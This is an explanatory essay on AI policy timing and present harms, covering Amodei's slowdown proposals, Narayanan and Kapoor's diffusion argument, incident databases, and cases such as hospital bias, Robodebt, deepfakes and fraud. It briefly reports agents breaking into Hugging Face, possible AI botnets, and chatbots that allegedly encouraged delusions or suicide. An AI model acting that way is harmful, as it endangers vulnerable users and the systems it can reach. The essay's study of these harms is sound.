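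Some protections need little updating as AI improves. Negligence law, for example, makes a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and it will apply to next year's models as it is now written. Dario Amodei wants any new AI law to leave this liability intact but doesn't think it is enough on its own, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability may not be enough because courts award damages after someone has been hurt, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

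### Adaptation buffers

A new capability usually reaches a few people before it reaches everyone. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between its first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argued that trying to keep a dangerous capability from ever spreading is a poor strategy. The cost of building a model with that capability falls over time, so governments would have to control more and more people's computers. She would use the buffer to prepare society for when anyone can have the capability.

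For hacking, the buffer is only about six months, judging by how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Anthropic created a further buffer by holding Claude Mythos Preview back from general release.

Six months is enough time to fix many software flaws, but not to pass most laws. If a law takes 24 months and the buffer lasts six, legislators have to start 18 months before the capability appears. If time horizons double every four months, the best models at that point would have about one twenty-third of the time horizon of the models that first show the capability.

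An October 2026 scare over PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, shows how a delay can unfold on a smaller scale. Security researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and PHP shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. But word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

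By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. This is evidence against the worst fear, that attackers would get in almost everywhere within hours. It is weaker evidence about the following months, because a fix protects a site only once the owner installs it. Suppose 10 million sites need the fix, and each week it is installed on half of those still exposed. After four weeks, 625,000 sites are still exposed. AI had helped to find the flaws, but the last part of the response delay depended on how quickly a very large number of site owners installed the fix.

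### Acting early or acting late

Legislators who start work before a capability appears have to guess what it will look like. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and people depend on it, so changing course is difficult and expensive.

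In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic did not ask for stricter laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know exactly how the risk would arise or how to test for it. A detailed law could have burdened developers with pointless paperwork and still missed the main danger. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping the evidence would let legislators write better-targeted rules later.

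By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because of Mythos Preview, and that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI. He now wanted binding tests for the most capable models. His account shows the downside of waiting as well as the reasons for it, since Congress had not passed such a law when Mythos Preview appeared.

Another way out of the dilemma is to start with rough rules and revise them often. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, compares this to the way AI companies release an early product and improve it. His main example is the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. Such promises are often vague and poorly justified, which Karnofsky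 accepts because he thinks mature research on the risks could easily take decades. He would rather critics asked how often companies revise their promises and whether the companies resolve the open questions.

If a company revises a rule every six months, the time horizon grows two- or threefold between revisions, compared with 11- or 64-fold if a revision takes two years. But a company that can correct a rule quickly can also loosen it quickly, as Anthropic did in August 2026 with its threshold for novel biological weapons.

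Slow rules can also delay benefits. Amodei points out that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly because regulators assume most candidates will fail. If AI produces many more good drugs, he expects a backlog. He therefore wants faster approval of drugs that AI helps discover, along with stricter oversight of the AI itself.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

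In June, Amodei mostly wanted governments to move faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he added that companies should improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, chiefly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The earliest date in that forecast is March 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

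Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, but he later came to think that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would use the time to train and test models more carefully, study how to align them with human values, work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and spend longer on evaluations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

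He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take partly in parallel:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside experts continuing access like that of its employees. The experts check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government help.
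3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and try to find ways of checking that everyone complies.

The plan would slow training without stopping it. It would reduce risk only if researchers used the extra time well and every company close to the frontier slowed down. There is a little evidence on the first condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how many of those problems were serious.

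OpenAI had also slowed down. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it secured its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, at "a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards.

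These pauses gave engineers time to act but were too short for legislators. If doublings take four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, while a law that takes two years spans six doublings.

### Support, refusals and the charge of self-interest

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him in public. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Outlook India noted that neither Altman's statement nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan.

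US President Donald Trump refused, arguing that a slowdown would give away America's lead over China. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and called the companies' fears a hoax. But later that month, he put the lead at a year or more, according to remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A six-week pause would use up only a small part of that lead, but one or two years of slower progress could use up all of it unless China slowed down too. That is why Amodei combined his plan with limits on selling advanced chips to China.

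The Chinese government objected to that combination. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global cooperation on AI. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) adds that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither statement ruled out slower development under an agreement that treated China as an equal, but Beijing did not propose such an agreement. Before meeting Xi Jinping in late September, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

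Parts of the plan went ahead anyway, in weaker forms. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a further dialogue for November. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The companies had begun to let evaluators in by then, though Mowshowitz later complained that evaluators got less access than employees because the companies wanted to protect their trade secrets.

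David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. He told companies frightened of their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that slowing down was in their own interest, since they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

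The charge became stronger when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date for the training run or could check the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a run by more than a month. It had also kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

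The companies' self-interest is a good reason to distrust a pause that people can't verify, and to keep the companies from writing the rules alone. It is a weaker reason to reject the argument about delay, because capability grows by the same amount during a two-year legislative process whoever points it out. Amodei also did not ask for protection from the lawsuits that Sacks mentioned. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is mostly honest but that the plan has serious flaws, beginning with the two governments that would have to support it.

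### From invention to adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distinguish a system's capability from its power, doubt that capability growth deserves this much attention. A new model has to pass through several stages before it changes much outside the laboratory. Narayanan, in slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each:

1. **Invention.** Researchers develop a new method or capability, such as large language models.
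2. **Innovation.** Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code.
3. **Early adoption.** Individuals learn what they can do with the products. Some people, for example, now make simple apps with AI.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, laws and habits change to take full advantage of the technology. Narayanan's example is extreme personalisation.

The last two stages make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through society after its invention. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention may do little to speed up the whole. Suppose a capability takes one year to invent, two years to turn into a good product and ten years to spread. If AI halves the invention time, the total falls from 13 years to 12.5.

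Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes largely from work in which mistakes can kill. Hospitals have tried software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but Prospect reports that such tools often fail in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay describes one from the company Epic that had looked accurate in the developer's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Self-driving cars took much longer to develop than expected because unusual situations on the road are so varied. Organisations can be slow to change even when better technology exists. American air traffic control still depends on equipment from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious to everyone.

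Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform most fields. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restate their claim that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." Society therefore has many opportunities to intervene between a laboratory result and its effects, and less reason to worry about how fast laboratories make progress. They think this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power come from what people let it do and how fast institutions change.

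They take AI's effects seriously. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, and they admit that the harm flattering chatbots do to some users surprised most observers. Because such effects are hard to predict, they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and respond quickly. Their arguments about the economy and safety are separate, so someone can accept one and reject the other. Slow diffusion supports their economic forecast, while their safety argument is mainly that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment.

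On the Collingridge dilemma, they worry more about acting too early than too late. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors recommend new scholarship, they think that anything governments do today to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to be aimed at the wrong target. The reviewer adds that this objection applies to aggressive safety bills such as the one California's governor vetoed in 2024, but not to laws about deepfakes, misinformation or other harms of current systems.

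### Adoption in 2026

The figures for businesses fit their account fairly well. Four years after ChatGPT's release, a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The two surveys are compatible, since large companies employ far more people than small ones, and some employees use a chatbot their employer never adopted.

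Companies can also use AI without benefiting from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. In programming, where adoption is furthest along, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* People still have to review the code, test it and decide what to release.

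Individuals have adopted AI much faster than businesses. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and this didn't require institutions to reorganise or laws to change. Harms such as unhealthy dependence on a chatbot or dangerous medical advice can therefore occur early in adoption, long before AI has transformed any industry. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory allows for this, because using a chatbot at home counts as deployment. But it also means we can't use slow adoption by businesses to predict how soon such harms will reach many people.

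### Uses that need no diffusion

An attacker doesn't need the rest of society to adopt anything, and doesn't have to protect patients, satisfy a regulator or retrain staff, as a hospital does. A hospital can't use a sepsis tool that misses two cases in three, but a criminal can make good use of a program that fails 999 times in 1,000, because it still gets into 100 computers if it tries 100,000.

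Slow institutions might help the attacker. A hospital that takes years to adopt new software may also take a long time to replace the old, vulnerable version, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring can also lengthen the response delay. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a related objection, accepting that the effects of AI may come gradually at first but denying that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. The essay concludes that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders can use AI too, and the audits that found the PHP flaws support this. Attackers still have to get past those defences, which are an outside limit of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

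AI developers' own research is a harder case for the theory, because a company that invents a model can use it the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their guide that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. Fully autonomous self-improvement still has not happened, as OpenAI stressed in a September post described in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, partial self-improvement has already sped up development there, and this did not depend on adoption by the slow businesses in the Census Bureau's survey.

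Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that better models will still have to pass through the later stages before they change the economy. That answer works for drug discovery or office work, but less well for accidents inside the laboratory, since the break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing models. A regulator who waited for a product launch would have missed every one of those incidents, even if a test with an internet connection could be called a deployment. OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the growing risks of developing and testing models internally.

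Amodei's latest proposal would introduce a new delay in AI development. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days. That is still very short compared with the years a hospital might take to adopt AI, but it would give evaluators some time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one.

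## Harms already occurring and how they are counted

An accident inside an AI company usually becomes public only if the company discloses it. Far more people see the harm that AI does in everyday use, but nobody keeps a complete record of it, so researchers combine evidence from incident databases, court cases, surveys and population studies.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about AI failures and misuse, and anyone can submit a case. Its editors combine reports of the same event into one numbered incident. They recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). By late September 2026, the numbering had reached 1697.

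The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has automated this counting. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort AI-related events from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. The models pick out incidents, in which an AI system led to actual harm, and hazards, in which an AI system could plausibly lead to it. At the start of December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The monthly count had reached 435 at the start of the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

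These totals are a poor guide to how many people AI has hurt. Of nine entries dated 2 December 2026 in the OECD's monitor, six were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity and a talk to Greek students about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). The OECD also admits that its software is likely to treat an article published more than four days after an event as a separate event, so one long-running story can produce several entries.

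People choose the cases in the AI Incident Database, so its contents depend on where they look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), written by one of the database's editors, lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. That rate, equivalent to 592 a year, doesn't show a large jump from 362, because many of the additions describe events from earlier years. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had decided to work back through its local news. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 cases listed under political influence. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

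### What a rising count means

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six conditions that must be met before a harm is entered in an incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident.

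If half of all harms pass each filter, only 1.6% end up in the database. If the share rises to 60% at each filter, 4.7% do. The count would triple even though AI had done no more harm than before.

The number of recorded incidents is therefore a product of three things:

**recorded incidents = number of uses × harmful incidents per use × share recorded**

The 55% rise in 2025 fits very different combinations of these. The changes in use and recording below are invented.

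| Change in use | Change in share recorded | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 55% | Up 55% |
| Doubles | None | Down 22% | Up 55% |
| Doubles | Up by half | Down 48% | Up 4% |

Choosing between the rows requires a denominator, the number of uses, which nobody outside the company knows for most AI products. The OECD instead divides incidents by the number of AI news events, and finds that this share has fallen. But the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about other AI topics, such as companies' stock prices. Atherton acknowledged to TIME that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise in his own database (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

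Driverless cars are one of the few cases where incident counts drawn from news can be compared with better records. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four driverless-car incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123, so variation in one explains less than 2% of the variation in the other.

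Abraham and colleagues also divided the news incidents from December 2020 to November 2024 by miles driven. The raw count was flat and the rate per mile seemed to fall, although the fall was small enough to be chance. They expect that without this kind of context, incident reports will persuade people that AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only being used more.

The filters also exclude some victims more often than others. Dramatic harm to a well-off English speaker is likely to make the news, while a tenant rejected by a screening program may never learn that software was involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that, for the same reason, the databases overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world.

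### Courts, surveys and population studies

Lawyers can make a company hand over internal records and question its staff under oath, so a court case can establish details that no journalist could. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and a settlement often leaves the facts undecided. The number of lawsuits is also a weak measure of harm. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out in a discussion of incident indices, the number depends on how the legal market responds to AI as well as on how much damage AI does.

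A survey of a random sample can estimate the share of people harmed, and it includes people whose cases were never reported in the news. But respondents can report only what they noticed. Someone who lost money to a caller with a familiar voice may not know whether the voice was synthetic. Companies can examine their own users' conversations, as OpenAI did for signs of suicidal intent, but this measures exposure rather than harm.

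Population studies compare outcomes across a whole group, such as a hospital's patients or a country's workers, and can find harm that no individual could see. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that hospitals need these studies because a doctor sees a program's alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how well the program works for thousands.

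### The hospital program that predicted costs

A population study uncovered one of the best-documented harms from a simple system. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They obtained the program's scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

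The scores were unfair because Black patients were sicker, on average, than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The program predicted how much each patient would cost, not how ill they were, on the assumption that sick people cost more. Overall, Black patients in the study had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more, because unequal access to care meant less was spent on them at the same level of illness. Cost looked like a good stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, so a developer could have tested the program carefully and been satisfied with it.

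Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%. They worked from records, so the result shows who would have been offered help but not how much healthier they would have become. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers later developed a corrected version of the tool that was much fairer and more accurate. The findings came from one program at one medical centre, according to the same article. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year, but multiplying one centre's result by that number would not give a national total.

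### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme needed even less capability, because it relied on averaging. From 2015 to 2019, the government divided people's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency.

Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The formula therefore treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, and she gets a bill for benefits she was entitled to.

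The Independent reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2019, the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful. In 2020, the government cancelled all debts that relied on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. According to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024), a Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the income rules of the Social Security Act. The commission also found evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

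That evidence led the victims' lawyers to reopen the original settlement. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts. Journalists and the victims' families have also linked the scheme to several suicides, but a suicide is much harder to attribute to the scheme than a false debt is.

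Robodebt barely qualifies as AI under the OECD's definition, which covers a machine that "infers" its outputs from the input it receives. It averaged people's income by dividing the annual figure by 26. It is still useful evidence about automated decisions, because it shows how much harm a government can do by using a computer to apply a bad rule to everyone. But it is evidence of bad administration at least as much as of dangerous technology.

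### Chatbots, children and people in distress

Claims about chatbots are harder to settle because they concern what went on in someone's mind, though some of the facts are well documented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-year-old who had a months-long relationship with a persona on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and died by suicide. It also describes how My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its messaging app in 2023, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

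Other claims are still before the courts. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

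OpenAI faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. In one widely reported case, 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly reinforced his distress. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT contributed to his death, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026).

The main dispute is over causation. A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote but not what the person would have done without it. Comparing the suicide rates of users and non-users wouldn't settle that, because people in distress may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. A better study would compare similar users before and after a company changed its product, or users who got the change at different times. The company would have to share its data for either comparison.

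Character.AI, which investors once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will continue and that the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of under-18s. None of these events establishes that the chatbot caused a death.

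### Sexualised deepfakes

Causation is much simpler for sexualised deepfakes, because making and sharing the image is itself the harm. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes and shared them in messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, so checks on its users' ages or moods would not have protected them. The European Union has banned such apps since 2 December 2026.

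Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and coded a third of them as sexualisation or sexual exploitation. Slower harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, are probably underrepresented among reported incidents because they rarely produce an event that a newspaper can describe.

Incident counts also poorly reflect the scale of this kind of harm. In late December 2025, xAI updated its chatbot Grok, and users began using it to sexualise photographs of real women and minors. Booth cites one estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. A database might count all of these images as one incident, the same as the Almendralejo case. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. xAI limited its image tools to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

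By early December 2026 New Mexico had sued Musk, xAI and X. The state alleges that Grok produced sexual abuse material involving real children from New Mexico, and that the companies ignored repeated warnings. The practice itself is established, but the number of images and the companies' responsibility for what users requested are open to dispute.

Abraham and colleagues tested whether deepfake incidents of all kinds had grown faster than use of the tools. They had 296 incidents from 2017 to September 2025 but no direct measure of use, so they used the popularity of eight open-source projects on the programmers' site GitHub instead. After they adjusted for this and for media attention, the rate of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held when they varied their assumptions, but the popularity of software among programmers may be a poor measure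 of how many people use it to make fakes.

### Fraud and influence campaigns

Fraudsters use the same techniques to impersonate people their victims trust. Researchers at Cybernews counted 346 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, slightly fewer than Stanford HAI, perhaps because they counted earlier. Of these, 132 were fraud cases, 107 of which involved deepfake impersonation. A woman in Florida lost $15,000 to scammers who cloned her daughter's voice. A British widow lost about £500,000 to people posing as the actor Jason Momoa.

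Victims' losses are usually well documented, but AI's involvement is often less certain, so the editors of the database put "purportedly" in many of their titles. Booth reports that more than a third of all incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. How much AI added is even harder to determine, because criminals pretended to be relatives in trouble long before they could clone a voice. If 1,000 calls deceive five people without cloning and eight with it, AI is responsible for three of the eight losses, but nobody has published those two numbers for real scams.

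It is also hard to tell what influence campaigns would have achieved without AI. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT alongside older methods (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI said the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

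The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. OpenAI's account is good evidence that the campaigns took place, because the company can see what people do with its product. But an official denial shows only that someone noticed a claim, and there is no evidence of how many people changed their minds or votes.

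### Young people's jobs

Three findings from 2026 bear on whether AI is costing young people work:

| Country | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August) | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers |
| France | Banque de France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October) | Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount |
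| Canada | Statistics Canada, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November) | No broad evidence that AI has substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

The French results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees and 20 leave each year. If it hires 18 replacements instead of the usual 20, hiring falls by 10% but headcount by only 2%, and a 2% drop is easy to miss in a national survey. A gap in employment could then open slowly over several years.

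The Canadian result leaves it uncertain how much of the decline AI caused. If young people also find it harder to get jobs that AI can't do, something else, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of the decline. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs removes the influence of anything that affects both equally. But many of the most exposed jobs are in programming, and technology companies could have cut their hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Together, the three studies make it plausible that AI has had some effect on young people in exposed jobs, and they are evidence that it has not caused mass unemployment so far.

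### Which of these harms depend on capability

A capability test would have missed the hospital program's bias, because its designers had chosen the wrong thing for it to predict, and Robodebt had no capability to test. Tests also tend to miss the harm a chatbot can do to a lonely teenager. Jiao and colleagues point out that such tests usually judge one reply at a time, but a conversation can create dependence over weeks without any reply breaking a rule.

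They assigned each of their 1,331 incidents one main failure. This was how people had designed, deployed or governed the product in 59% of incidents, misuse in 22%, and an error by the model or its software in only 15%. The two coders agreed only moderately about these categories, so the shares are provisional. An ordinary error can become serious. A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him because nobody had checked the alert first.

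Other harms depended on recent gains in capability. Companion chatbots could not hold months of convincing conversation until language models improved, and schoolchildren could not make realistic fake nudes in seconds until image models did. Tests could have shown that these abilities existed, but not who would use them or how often. Fraud and propaganda existed long before AI, but recent models added cheap voice cloning and fluent text in any language. If AI is reducing the hiring of young programmers, that also depends on models being able to do some of their work.

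Of the harms already occurring, hacking depends most directly on AI capability. The OECD's monitor lists a breach of Canadian government networks, reported on 1 December 2026, in which attackers using AI-assisted tools compromised 125,000 documents and affected 4,600 people and organisations. Earlier tests of AI hacking ability had pointed to the risk of attacks like this one. It is unclear how much the AI contributed to the breach.

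| Harm | Capability needed | Scale of use | Strength of causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals overlooking sicker Black patients | Low: a forecast of costs | Similar tools cover about 200 million Americans a year | Strong at one hospital; national total unknown |
| False welfare debts | Almost none: an average | More than 440,000 people | Strong for the debts, weaker for the suicides |
| Chatbot harm to minors and people in distress | Moderate: long, fluent conversation | More than a billion weekly users of ChatGPT alone | Disputed in individual cases; no reliable total |
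| Sexualised deepfakes | Moderate: realistic image editing | Thousands of images an hour from one chatbot, by one estimate | Strong |
| Impersonation fraud | Moderate: copying a voice or face | Unknown; 107 recorded cases in 2025 | Strong for the losses, weak for AI's share of them |
| Influence campaigns | Moderate: fluent text and plausible documents | Nearly 100 articles in the Iranian campaign | Strong that they took place, weak that they persuaded anyone |
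| Fewer jobs for young people | Moderate to high: doing junior staff's work | A quarter of US businesses use AI | Mixed |
| Break-ins with AI help | High: finding and exploiting software flaws | Possibly few attackers, but many targets | Strong for the break-ins, unclear for AI's contribution |

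## Whether present harms should take priority

A regulator who accepted every row of that table would still have to decide what to work on first. Supporters of the present-harm argument say the people AI is already hurting should come before those it might hurt later. They give several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Reasons to put present harms first

We know that present harms are real, while a catastrophe may never happen. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports that the law professor Ryan Calo urged people, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, to concentrate on privacy, bias and environmental damage because these are "actually happening".

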